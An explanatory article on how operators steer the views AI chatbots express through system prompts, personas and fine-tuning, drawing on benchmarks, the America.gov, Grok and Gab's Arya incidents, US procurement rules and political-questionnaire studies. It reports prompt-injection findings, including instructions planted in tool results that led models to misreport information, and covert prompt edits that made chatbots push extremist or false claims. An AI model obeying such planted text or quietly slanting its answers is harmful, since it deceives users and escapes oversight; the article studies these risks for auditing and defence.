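# How system prompts and personas shape the views AI agents express

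## How an operator gives an AI agent a point of view

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what is likely to come next. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the best-known models, and many other organizations, such as banks, clinics and city councils, deploy them. The organization that deploys a model is its operator, the one that trained it is its developer, and whoever talks to it is its user. An AI agent is a model that acts over several steps, for example by searching, running code or writing to other programs.

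The operator usually writes a system prompt, a text placed before the conversation that the model has been trained to treat as standing instructions. The operator can use it to give the model a persona, a described identity such as a profession, a demographic group or a set of convictions. The operator can also say how the model should treat people who disagree with it.

A resident might ask the transport assistant on a city's website whether the city should introduce a congestion charge, a fee for driving into the centre at busy hours. Economists, shopkeepers and commuters answer that question differently. The assistant's answer can also vary, depending on text that the city's staff wrote and the resident never sees.

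### What the model receives

A model carries nothing over from one answer to the next, so the operator's software sends it a single long input for every answer. For the transport assistant, the input might contain these parts.

| Part of the input | Who writes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The operator, sometimes with additions from the developer | "You are the city's transport assistant" |
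| Conversation | The user and the model in turn | The resident's question and the replies so far |
| Retrieved text and tool results | Whoever wrote the page or keeps the database | A council report, a newspaper article, a traffic count |
| Stored memory | The product's software, from earlier sessions, or the user | "Lives in the suburbs, drives to work" |

The user normally sees only the conversation. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how it wants its models to behave, that users may not know the operator's messages exist and that users and operators may have different goals. In many applications, the model also has no way of knowing whether there is a user separate from the operator.

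Because the software resends everything each time, it can also drop a part without anyone noticing. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) traced one such fault in an always-on personal agent named Paul, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The connecting software put Paul's persona in the system prompt when a session began but left it out whenever the session resumed, although it kept the conversation. One day the agent answered its user's greeting by referring to Paul as somebody else.

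Fraile Navarro then recreated the fault. Of 40 sessions that lost the persona and went through at least one automated check-in, 37 failed, and in 31 of those the agent treated Paul as a third party. When the software sent the persona on every turn, none of 20 sessions failed. But the conversation also preserves some of the identity. When a human exchange with many references to the persona replaced the automated check-in, the agent stayed Paul in all 20 sessions.

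### Whose instruction wins

When several people write instructions into the same input, those instructions sometimes clash. For example, the resident may tell the assistant to forget the council's line and admit the charge is a scam. AI developers train models to handle such clashes with an instruction hierarchy, a ranking of sources in which the higher one prevails. In OpenAI's version, the company's fixed rules come first, followed by its system messages, the operator's instructions, the user's instructions, and finally a set of guidelines that context alone can override. (OpenAI calls the operator "the developer" and uses "system message" only for its own messages.) Web pages and other tool results have no authority unless a higher instruction gives them some. OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, which sets out this ranking, on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and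 beneficial AI*, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) that the ranking remains "fundamentally unchanged".

Models are trained to follow this ranking, but they don't always do so. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), by three researchers at the security firm HiddenLayer, tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 staged conflicts, five times each. When a user asked for something the system prompt ruled out, the models followed the system prompt 84.6% of the time on average. When the conflicting instruction was in text returned by a tool, such as an email or a web page, they kept to the user's task only 69.6% of the time. Overall scores for the configurations ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. Averages on comparable tasks with no conflict were above 96%, so the conflict itself accounts for most of the failures.

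The models followed rules about permitted topics and stances 93.8% of the time when users tried to override them, the highest rate for any type of rule. But these rules were fairly simple, such as a ban on disparaging something, and each test allowed the user only one message. When a tool result contained an instruction to misreport its information, the models resisted only 45.4% of the time. So a resident will seldom talk the transport assistant out of its stance in one message, but a sentence planted in an article it fetches could well change what it reports. This risk varies widely by model. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every instruction in a tool result in the test, while Qwen 3 235B resisted about one in twenty.

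The wording of a system prompt also affects how often a model follows it. McCauley and colleagues found that compliance rose from 78.3% to 93.2% when they strengthened the rule and added a line about ignoring attempts to override it.

In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models, which anyone can download and run. They wrote 41 pairs of incompatible instructions that a program could check, such as answering in a data format or in plain prose. Given only one instruction, every model followed it at least 94% of the time. When the models received both, the share of answers that followed the system prompt ranged from 10% to 96%.

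The team also placed both instructions in the user's message, to test whether models follow an instruction more often when it is in the system prompt. Three models did, two showed almost no difference, and the other three, two Llama models and Qwen2.5-7B, followed it less often. Gemma-3-27B, one of the two that showed almost no difference, has no separate place for a system prompt, so the software joins the operator's text to the user's. The instructions were about format and style, so the results don't directly show how system prompts affect the opinions a model expresses. Still, an operator who runs an open model on its own machines cannot assume that its system prompt will take priority over the user's instructions.

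Developers and operators often have a second model grade the first one's answers, but this check may miss answers that obey the user and break the system prompt. Most judge models tested in *IF-RewardBench* (2026) did worse than random guessing on examples drawn largely from conflicts between the system prompt and the user, because they tended to prefer answers of this kind.

### Four ways to set a viewpoint

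Here is a short invented system prompt for the assistant of an invented city.

> You are the senior transport planner of the city of Harwick. You believe a congestion charge is the fairest way to cut traffic in the centre. When a resident disagrees, set out the best arguments on both sides before you reply. Keep answers under 150 words.

The first sentence is a role label, which gives the model a job but no opinions. The model fills in whatever its training text associates with senior transport planners, which may well include some sympathy for road pricing. Similarly, an operator that writes "You are a CFO" will probably get a chief financial officer who worries about costs, even though the prompt doesn't mention them. An operator that relies on role labels can end up with an agent expressing opinions that nobody in the organisation wrote down or checked.

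The second sentence states convictions, which leaves much less to guesswork. Operators and researchers sometimes wrap convictions in a life story. Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026), in *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, wrote twenty such characters into system prompts for a repeated game in which two players each choose to split a prize or steal it. One was Catarina, 30, who values keeping her word above all else. Another was Pedro, 28, who is charming and always after profit. The effect of a persona also depended on the underlying model. Two of the four models they tried cooperated fairly steadily throughout, while the other two played more varied strategies.

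Harwick's third sentence is a rule of conduct for handling disagreement, and it would work equally well with the opposite conviction. The fourth sentence only limits length. A rule of conduct can also stand alone, as when an operator writes "present both sides" and gives the assistant no opinion of its own.

In fine-tuning, the developer, or an operator with access to the model, trains it further on chosen examples. This changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, so the viewpoint persists even when the system prompt is empty. A resident who obtained Harwick's prompt would find no trace of the viewpoint there.

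OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists point of view among the things that operators and users may steer, but they have to ask for it explicitly. Under the October revision, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the model should not adopt a perspective merely because it seems to be what people want to hear. Adjusting an answer to agree with the user is called sycophancy, and from the outside it can look very much like an assigned viewpoint.

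### What the instructions can change

Suppose three residents write to the Harwick assistant.

The first asks whether the charge is a good idea. The assistant's stated view is the position its answer expresses. To tell whether the system prompt changed that view, one needs a baseline, which is the answer the same model gives with no persona and no instruction to favour a side. If the baseline is a list of considerations and Harwick's assistant replies that the charge is the fairest option, the prompt has changed the stated view.

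The second resident objects that the charge penalizes hospital staff who start at five in the morning, before the buses run. The assistant now has to handle disagreement, and its opening opinion doesn't determine how it will do so. It might concede the point and suggest an exemption, repeat its case more firmly, or drop its position to please the resident.

The third user pastes in figures from a trial of the charge and asks whether it worked. Car trips into the centre fell by a tenth, but roadworks shut the main bridge for half of the period. A careful analyst would answer that the figures cannot show how much of the fall the charge caused, because the bridge closure may also have reduced trips. An assistant with a lean, meaning an instruction to favour one of several defensible options, may credit the charge with the whole fall, in which case the instruction has changed the conclusion it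 draws from the evidence.

These effects can occur separately. An operator could forbid its assistant to express any opinion, and the assistant could still interpret every ambiguous traffic count in the charge's favour. Another operator could have its assistant argue openly for the charge but report honestly that the trial proved nothing. The resident can discount open advocacy, but a slanted reading of the figures is much harder to spot when the assistant claims to be neutral. A test of opinions alone therefore cannot establish a model's steerability, which is how far instructions can change its answers.

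### Why the instructions work, and what a stated view is evidence of

One sentence can give a model a planner's outlook, and the usual explanation lies in how these models are trained. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text by a vast range of authors, and predicting a passage well means predicting what that kind of author would write next. Later training settles the model on one character, a helpful assistant, but a persona instruction gets it to write as one of the other kinds of author it learned to predict.

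Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used system prompts to cast each of three open models in 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. They put the same 240 questions to every role and recorded the model's internal activity as it answered, then identified the main directions along which that activity differed between roles. In all three models, the direction with the largest differences had fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts at one end and evaluators and consultants at the other. The default assistant was very near the consultants' end. When the researchers shifted a model's activity away from that end, the model took on assigned roles more completely and was more likely to stop describing itself as an AI.

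Lu and colleagues also examined one of the three models, Gemma 2 27B, as it was before assistant training, and found nearly the same directions. The result shows that this earlier version already distinguished the characters. It doesn't show that it could have played them equally well, because it was processing answers written by the finished model. They conclude that later training moves a model towards the assistant character but ties it there only loosely. This makes personas easy to assign, but it also allows persona drift, a gradual slide out of character in long sessions.

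If this account is right, the view in an answer belongs to the character that the prompt sets up. If Harwick's prompt said "least fair" instead of "fairest", the same model would probably argue the other way to the next resident. Neither answer is good evidence of what the model believes, if it believes anything. Removing the prompt would not show what the model believes either, because the model would then answer as the assistant, another character, whose opinions reflect the developer's choices in training.

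An agent's manner may not match what it says about itself. In Fraile Navarro's experiments, some of the agents that had lost Paul's persona went back to chatting normally once the user contradicted them. When he asked 18 of these agents who was speaking, only one answered as Paul, and most of the rest said they were Claude. All 17 agents that still had the persona in their system prompt answered as Paul.

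## What operators have told deployed chatbots to say, and the rules they work under

Harwick's assistant is invented, but operators of real chatbots have used system prompts to give them opinions and forbid certain topics. At least one operator has lost track of who was editing its prompt. Outsiders usually noticed odd answers first and learned about the instructions behind them later, if at all.

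### America.gov

The US government launched a chatbot on America.gov on 29 September 2026 to help people find federal services. It runs on Google's Gemini and on Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, according to *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026). Journalists asked it about politics within hours, and *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026) reports the answers the Associated Press received. President Trump falsely claims that fraud cost him the 2020 election, but the chatbot replied that official sources showed no fraud large enough to change the outcome. It also attributed recent warming largely to human emissions, though Trump has called climate change a hoax.

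The chatbot's answers began to change while Trump was still speaking at the launch event. When the Associated Press asked about the election again, it replied that it couldn't answer "political questions". It gave the same reply when asked whether Trump had been impeached or convicted of felonies. Katz (2026), in *Trump’s New AI Website Says Biden Won 2020 Election*, also reported on launch day that the chatbot had stopped answering.

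At about 9:15 the next morning, Lotz asked who won the 2020 election, and the chatbot refused to answer, listing election results among the topics it would not discuss. A colleague in Arkansas asked about the same election and was told that Biden had won. The chatbot kept contradicting Trump about inflation, according to The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). By the time Lotz's article appeared that afternoon, the chatbot was giving Lotz its original answers again.

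Nobody outside the government has established why this happened. In its headline for the Associated Press report, Fortune wrote that the White House made the chatbot stop, but the timing alone doesn't prove it. The White House said only that it would keep updating the site. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, did not immediately answer Lotz's questions about the site's guardrails.

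David Nesting, a former federal technology official, gave Lotz several innocent explanations. An election question may be so close to what a model treats as too political that the model answers it on one try and refuses on the next. Gemini and Grok may also have different thresholds. And the site may reuse a stored answer for up to two hours. Storage could explain why two people got different answers at the same moment, but not the first refusal, which a model or a filter had to produce.

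The refusals that Lotz and The Straits Times reported both contained the phrase "political commentary", as did the chatbot's reply when Lotz's newsroom asked for its instructions. This suggests that the site has a written rule about politics. The rule may have been there from the start but applied unevenly, or somebody may have added it during the launch. The second seems somewhat more likely because newsrooms got answers first and refusals later that day, but they tried only a handful of questions. Even if somebody did add the rule that day, the motive would be unclear, since an operator can have good reason to keep a services website off politics. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs an AI evaluation foundation, told Lotz that the pattern could be due to chance or to guardrails that favour the president's party.

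### Grok in May and July 2025

xAI is both the developer and the operator of Grok, which answers people who tag it in posts on the social network X. On 14 May 2025, Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about unrelated subjects. xAI announced the next day that somebody had made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review and to monitor the bot around the clock.

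xAI never released the altered prompt, as Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, point out, so its wording remains unknown. Users caught the change because it misfired. If Grok had given the new line only to people who asked about South Africa, far fewer users would have had any reason to suspect an edit.

In early July, xAI added a line to Grok's published prompt that told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. Many people blamed the new line, and xAI deleted it.

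Four days later, xAI gave a different explanation. It said a software update, live for 16 hours, had reactivated old instructions. These included instructions not to fear offending people who are politically correct and to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering. According to xAI, they led Grok to echo extremist posts. Outsiders could not test this account. If it is right, those who relied on the published file had focused on the wrong sentence.

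xAI also described a fault that required no instruction about opinions. When users asked Grok 4 what it thought about something, the model sometimes searched for what Musk or xAI had said and aligned its answer with that. By the company's account, the model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own but knew who had made it. That resembles what a role label does. xAI changed the prompt to stop it.

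### Arya, a chatbot built to take a side

Gab, a social network popular with the far right, built its chatbot Arya to express a particular viewpoint. Its founder, Andrew Torba, had complained about the liberal leanings of existing chatbots and urged Christians to build their own. In February 2024, *Wired* reported that Arya revealed its instructions when asked. Gab had told it to believe that the Holocaust narrative is exaggerated, that climate change is a scam and that the 2020 election was rigged.

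Models sometimes invent instructions when people ask for them, so text recovered by asking needs checking, for example by asking repeatedly and in different words. Arya's convictions matched the product's purpose. People who choose a chatbot from Gab have a fair idea of its politics before they type anything, unlike visitors to America.gov. But knowing a chatbot's politics doesn't make its claims about history true, and some of Arya's instructions concerned plain matters of fact.

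### What developers allow

OpenAI and Anthropic both let operators tell a chatbot to express a viewpoint, within limits. OpenAI's Model Spec allows this when the operator explicitly asks for it. Its 2025 text permitted general political persuasion, including for a candidate or party. It prohibited political manipulation, meaning the mass production of manipulative content or messages crafted to exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group. Under that text, Harwick's assistant could argue for the congestion charge to everyone, but it could not use its stored memory that a resident's child has asthma to persuade her.

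The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 compares the operator to a fairly trusted employer. It says Claude should follow an operator's instructions if they plausibly have a legitimate business reason, but should give the operator less benefit of the doubt the more harm an instruction could do. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested political questions and generally keep its own opinions to itself, but operators can change these defaults. They can also give Claude another name and personality and have it keep the system prompt confidential.

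Operators may not turn Claude against its users, or have it deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. Under the constitution, creating a false impression through selective framing is also deception. So if Harwick's assistant ran on Claude, it could openly advocate the charge, but it should refuse to attribute the whole fall in traffic to the charge, because the main bridge was also shut at the time.

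Models don't always follow these documents, which apply only to the companies' own models. An operator that runs an open model on its own machines may have to accept a licence, but the developer doesn't see the operator's prompt.

### The US rules on neutral models

The federal government has its own rules for the models it buys. On 23 July 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which set two "Unbiased AI Principles". *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) quotes both. The truth-seeking principle requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The ideological neutrality principle bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's output, unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise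 readily accessible to the end user".

That exception makes the neutrality principle partly a disclosure rule. A vendor may sell the government a model with a lean if the user can readily find out about the lean. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the order, vendors can satisfy the principle by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or similar documents.

On 11 December 2025, the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies, issued a memo instructing agencies on how to follow the order, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The memo has been in force since 11 March 2026 and is due to lapse on 11 December 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence*. Hickok (2026) criticised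 the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

The GSA then had to write the principles into a contract clause. The March 2026 draft called for contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure compliance, but the June draft required them to ensure it, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *GSA issues a revised proposed clause governing AI data safeguarding requirements*. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to parts of the June draft, and the principles were one of the disputed points, according to Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

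The final version is milder. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that it no longer bans embedding "partisan or ideological judgments". Contractors must use "reasonable efforts" to make a model respond to factual questions and prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and they must acknowledge uncertainty. The government can still run automated tests for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend a model at any time. Contractors have seven days to report any change that materially increases the bias in a model's output.

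The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 as a class deviation, which lets the GSA use it before formal rulemaking. According to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), it covers chatbots, agentic systems and similar products that handle government data, but not models that a contractor uses only internally. Harper reports that in a memo of 20 October, the Pentagon's head of contracting policy told acquisition staff that the White House directives are mandatory and gave them template contract language to adapt.

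Critics of the earlier drafts welcomed the final clause but think it could still be abused. In Will (2026), *‘Hallelujah’*, the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman says the changes were made because the neutrality requirement is technically and contractually unworkable. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing models for bias. But she doesn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" means and worries that officials could use the label to exclude vendors whose content they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks an official could still pressure a vendor, though with less scope than under the drafts.

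The clause also places its duties on the contractor, so its reasonable-efforts requirement might not cover a slant that an agency's own staff wrote into the prompt of a model they had bought.

### Detecting a change nobody announced

An outsider who cannot see the prompt can still record the answers and check whether they change. Asking each question once isn't enough, because a model words its replies differently every time. To separate that ordinary variation from a real change, Kröger and Barkett used a statistical test that other researchers had devised to detect the use of copied system prompts.

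To watch Harwick's assistant, an auditor would proceed as follows.

1. Write a handful of open questions about traffic and road pricing. Kröger and Barkett asked GPT-4o for five general questions on each topic they studied.
2. Put every question to the assistant several times and keep the answers as a first batch. Repeat this later for a second batch.
3. Use a separate program to turn each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
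4. Average the embeddings in each batch and measure how closely the two averages point in the same direction. This measure, the cosine similarity, is 1 when the directions are identical and falls as they diverge.
5. For each question, pool the answers from both batches, shuffle them and deal them into two new groups. Recalculate the similarity, and repeat this many times.

If the assistant hasn't changed, which batch an answer came from shouldn't matter, so the real batches should differ about as much as the shuffled ones. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the two groups differed at least as much as the real batches. Kröger and Barkett flagged a change when the p-value was below 0.05. Shuffling within each question keeps differences between questions from blurring the comparison.

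They then tested the method on prompts they altered themselves. In the first experiment, they gave the model a religious outlook. In the second, they made the model a believer in a conspiracy theory, such as the claim that Obama planted a spy in Trump's 2016 campaign, and instructed it to let the belief guide its answers without mentioning it. The questions covered politics in general but not the theory. The third used Grok 4's real system prompt, which is much longer, and a version rewritten with a conservative Christian slant. For comparison, each experiment also included pairs of batches from the same prompt.

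| Experiment | Models | Altered prompts flagged | Unaltered prompts flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious outlook | GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 | 222 of 231 | 3 of 69 |
| Hidden conspiracy belief | The same three | 185 of 186 | 2 of 114 |
| Slanted Grok 4 prompt | Grok 4 | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 |

The second row is the most useful for an auditor because it shows that a hidden conviction can affect answers to questions that never mention it. The third row is weaker evidence than it looks because all 37 detections concern the same rewritten prompt.

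A flag shows only that something changed. Kröger and Barkett acknowledge that even typing errors in a system prompt can trigger the test, so someone still has to read the answers to find out whether the stance moved and in which direction. Repeated checks also make a false alarm more likely. At a threshold of 0.05, an auditor who ran 20 independent checks on an unchanged chatbot would have about a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, so a long-running audit needs a stricter threshold.

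The method also needs a first batch of answers from before the change. It would have flagged nothing in Arya's answers if Gab's instructions were in place from the first day, because the answers would have been slanted consistently. It could also miss an instruction that affects only one narrow subject if none of the questions touched on that subject. Kröger and Barkett tested only changes to the system prompt, so it is unknown how well the method detects fine-tuning or altered retrieved text.

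An auditor with a batch of answers from the morning of the launch would probably have detected the refusals on America.gov. But the test assumes one fixed model and newly generated answers, and the site uses two models and may serve stored replies. Even a clear result would not have shown whether someone had edited the prompt, or why.

### Should operators have to publish their prompts?

Developers are among the main defenders of operators' freedom. OpenAI and Anthropic sell models to customers with very different purposes, and a chatbot that always gave both sides would suit some of them badly. A debating club may want an opponent that never concedes, and a campaign group may want help making its case. If Harwick's council had won an election on the promise of a congestion charge, it could reasonably want an assistant that explains the reasons for it. Torba defends building Arya by arguing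 that if every chatbot already reflects somebody's outlook, people who reject the prevailing one should be free to build another. McSherry's worry about the GSA clause also supports leaving operators some freedom, because a government that polices ideology has to decide what counts as ideology.

Operators can also be open about the viewpoint they give a chatbot. Jana Lasser, who studies social systems at the University of Graz, argues for openness in Lasser (2026), *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, prompted by an Anthropic study of how an agent's hidden leaning affects the experts working with it. If companies wrote their values into the prompts of all their agents, Lasser argues, an inspector could compare those prompts with the promises on the company's website. Governments could go further and let citizens vote on parts of the prompt that guides official work. That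 prompt could also include the country's constitution. But Lasser warns that when every agent in a government follows the same prompt, decisions become less varied and a mistake in the prompt affects every agent at once.

Kröger and Barkett leave legal limits to regulators, but they argue that outsiders must at least be able to detect steering, because a few companies could otherwise sway public opinion unnoticed. Trump's order makes disclosure one way for vendors to comply, and xAI began publishing its system prompts after a failure in May 2025.

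Many operators keep their prompts confidential, partly because a competitor could copy them. Publishing the prompts could also help people get around the safeguards. An operator could avoid both problems by disclosing only the stance, for example with a notice that the assistant supports the council's policy. That would tell Harwick's residents most of what they need to know, but they would need the full prompt to check that the notice was accurate.

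Even the full published prompt can be misleading, because other software may add instructions that it doesn't contain, as the July episode with Grok showed. The prompt also wouldn't reveal a viewpoint trained into the model, which Lasser considers a far more opaque form of steering.

The case for publication is strongest for government chatbots, because people who need a federal service can't get it elsewhere, as someone who dislikes Arya can switch to another chatbot. The next version of America.gov, due in early 2027, will let people fill in official forms and applications on the site, according to Lotz.

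## How far a system prompt moves the opinions a model states

Researchers measure how much a system prompt changes a model's stated opinions by comparing its answers to political questions under a persona with its baseline answers, since the text of a published prompt doesn't show its effect. On questionnaires that force a model to pick an answer, a long and strongly worded persona can move its answers most of the way to either end of the political scale. The effect can be much smaller when the prompt is short, or when the only cue is what the software remembers about the user.

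### Seven models and twelve personas

In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) tested seven commercial models: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek v3.1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3.6 Max Preview. They wrote twelve personas of 70 to 250 words, three each that were economically left-wing, economically right-wing, socially libertarian and socially authoritarian. The wording in each group ranged from moderate to radical. The most radical left-wing persona, for example, treated all wealth as structural theft.

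Each model answered 70 questionnaire items under every persona and under a baseline prompt with no persona. For each item, it had to choose one of five labels, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Ten runs of the full set produced 63,700 answers (7 models × 13 prompts × 70 items × 10 runs).

The scoring turned these answers into positions from 0 to 100 on four axes. The economic axis runs from free markets (0) to left-wing economics (100), the society axis from tradition to progress, the government axis from authority to liberty, and the diplomacy axis from nation to world.

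To measure how far a model moved, the researchers averaged its ten runs under each persona and plotted the result as a point on a map of the economic and society axes. They measured the straight-line distance from the model's baseline point to each persona's point, then averaged the twelve distances:

D = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₁₂) / 12, where each d = √((E − E₀)² + (S − S₀)²)

E and S are the model's economic and society scores under a persona, and E₀ and S₀ are its baseline scores. If the baseline scores are 60 and 65 and the persona scores are 30 and 25, the differences are 30 and 40, so the distance is 50.

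Kimi K2's stated opinions moved the most, by 33.3 points on average, and DeepSeek's the least, by 24.0. The margins of error for neighbouring models overlap, so the exact ranking is unreliable, but Kimi, Qwen and GPT-5 appear to move more than the other models. Prompt length doesn't explain the movement. A 228-word persona with no ideology moved DeepSeek by only 3.9 points, compared with an average of 37.8 for the four most radical personas.

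The team then split the variance in scores, a measure of how widely they spread, by cause. The persona accounted for 88.2% of the variance on the economic axis and 93.1% on the society axis, while the model accounted for 2.5% and 0.7%. Differences in how particular models reacted to particular personas accounted for another 8.4% on the economic axis and 5.1% on the society axis. Under these prompts, the persona predicts a score far better than the model does.

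### Why models can look easier to steer to the right

The most radical right-wing persona moved the models 52 points on average, and its left-wing counterpart moved them 38. The models had more room to move right, because all seven started in the progressive half of the society axis and all except Grok also started on the economic left. The larger shift therefore doesn't necessarily mean that models follow right-wing instructions more readily.

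Suppose a model starts at 70 on a scale from 0 (fully right) to 100 (fully left). A left-wing persona moves it 22 points to 92, which is 8 points from the left end. A right-wing persona moves it 58 points to 12, which is 12 points from the right end. The model is easier to steer right if we measure displacement (how far it moved), but easier to steer left if we measure proximity (how close it came to the target).

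Bućan and colleagues report both measures for the most radical version of each persona.

| Persona | Average distance moved | Average distance short of the target |
|---|---|---|
| Economic left | 37.76 | 7.85 |
| Economic right | 51.97 | 11.48 |
| Social libertarian | 25.50 | 27.27 |
| Social authoritarian | 49.30 | 17.09 |

The economic rows follow the pattern of the example, but the social rows don't. In the social rows, the authoritarian persona moved the models further than the libertarian one did and also brought them closer to its target. However, those rows use the society axis, and the personas were about liberty and authority, which the government axis measures directly. On the government axis, the models started at about 56, near the middle. The authoritarian persona lowered them to about 6, and the libertarian persona raised them to about 85. Although the models started nearer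 the libertarian end, the libertarian persona left them further from that end than the authoritarian persona left them from the other.

Bućan and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the starting positions rather than to greater compliance with right-wing or authoritarian prompts. This explanation fits the economic results well but can't account for all of the difference on the government axis. The team used only one wording for each persona, so the authoritarian text may have been more forceful.

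In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) found a similar tilt in seven open models. They had each model play 200,000 invented characters and respond to the 62 statements of the Political Compass, an online quiz that scores people from −10 to 10 on an economic and a social axis. They then added a political label to every character.

With "right leaning authoritarian", Llama 3.1 70B moved 4.7 points to the right on economics and 7.2 points towards authority. With "left leaning libertarian", it moved only 1.0 and 1.9 points the other way. Its characters already tended to give left-libertarian answers, so again they could not move as far in that direction.

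Bernardelle and colleagues also found that larger models moved further. Under the authoritarian label, the 7-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 shifted by 1.6 points on economics and 1.4 on the social axis, while the 72-billion-weight version shifted by 5.6 and 6.9. Under the "left leaning libertarian" label, three of the four small models moved right on economics instead of left, perhaps because the word "libertarian" suggests free markets.

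### What stronger wording cannot do

More extreme wording doesn't always move a model's stated opinions further. In Bućan and colleagues' tests, five of the seven models gave less left-wing economic answers under the most radical left-wing persona than under the middle version. In three of them, the total distance from the baseline also shrank. The researchers call this saturation.

The models chose the neutral label 1.9% of the time under the most radical left-wing persona, compared with 37.9% at baseline, so they weren't retreating into neutral answers. Training may limit how extreme a model's answers can become, which would fit research that finds ideology encoded inside models as something like a dial. The questionnaire could also be at fault, because a revolutionary who wants to abolish private property might well reject a modest tax rise, and the scoring would count that as a step to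 the right. Bućan and colleagues' data can't distinguish between these explanations.

Unusual combinations of views are also hard to produce. In two follow-up tests, the team wrote personas that combined an economic position with either a social position or a position on government. On the economic and society axes, every model came 6 to 13 points closer to the familiar pairings (left with progressive, right with traditional) than to the unusual ones (left with traditional, right with progressive). *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) likewise reports that models are relatively hard to move into an authoritarian-left position.

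Personas also changed answers on subjects they did not mention. One persona combined right-wing economics with support for strong authority and did not mention tradition or progress, but all seven models still moved into the traditional half of the society axis. An operator that asks for one conviction may therefore get others that usually accompany it. Some of this effect could come from the questionnaire, because a single item can count towards several axes.

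The seven models, each from a different company, also changed their answers on much the same questions. The researchers ranked the 70 questions by how far and in which direction each model's answer moved, then compared the rankings of every pair of models. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 no relation. The average correlation was 0.79 under the most radical authoritarian persona, and answers to about three-quarters of the questions moved in the same direction in all seven models. Under the moderate version, the average correlation was 0.46.

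A detailed persona determines many of the answers, so models given the same one should agree to some extent. The agreement might also come from similar training text or methods. Whatever the cause, an operator that switched to another supplier's model but kept a radical prompt would probably get a similar slant.

### Why another study found that the model matters most

Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, seem to have found the opposite. They gave seven models three political questionnaires with no persona, and worded the introduction to the questions in ten different ways. The choice of model accounted for 90% to 98% of the variance, depending on the axis, and the wording for less than 2%.

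The two results are compatible because the researchers varied different things. For example, two hypothetical models might score 45 and 55 on a scale from 0 to 100. If one wording raises both scores by one point and another lowers both by one point, the ten-point gap between the models accounts for 96% of the variance. If instead one persona raises both scores by 40 points and an opposed persona lowers both by 40, the models score 85 and 95 under the first and 5 and 15 under the second. They are still ten points apart, but that gap accounts for less than 2% of the variance.

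The persona's 88% share is of limited use to an operator because it depends on how extreme the personas are. Bućan and colleagues wrote theirs to span the political spectrum, and they acknowledge that this partly explains the large share. They argue that the design didn't guarantee the models' small share, because a model that refused to change its answers would have stood out. They have a fair point about refusals, but the shares must add up to 100%, so extreme personas shrink the models' share even if the models differ just as much. With a milder persona, the choice of model would probably matter more.

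Other researchers think wording matters more than Sakhawat and colleagues' figures imply. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues found that prompt phrasing can significantly change a model's score. *Navigating the digital spectrum* reports the same for language, instruction phrasing and answer format in most models. These findings don't necessarily conflict with Sakhawat and colleagues' figures, since an effect can be statistically significant and still small. Sakhawat and colleagues also kept the questions the same and varied only the text that introduced them.

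### When the model is free to decline

Bućan and colleagues warn that their format, in which the model chooses from five labels, may exaggerate steerability because it turns a hedged or mixed opinion into a definite position. A resident who asks Harwick's assistant about the congestion charge doesn't restrict its answer in this way.

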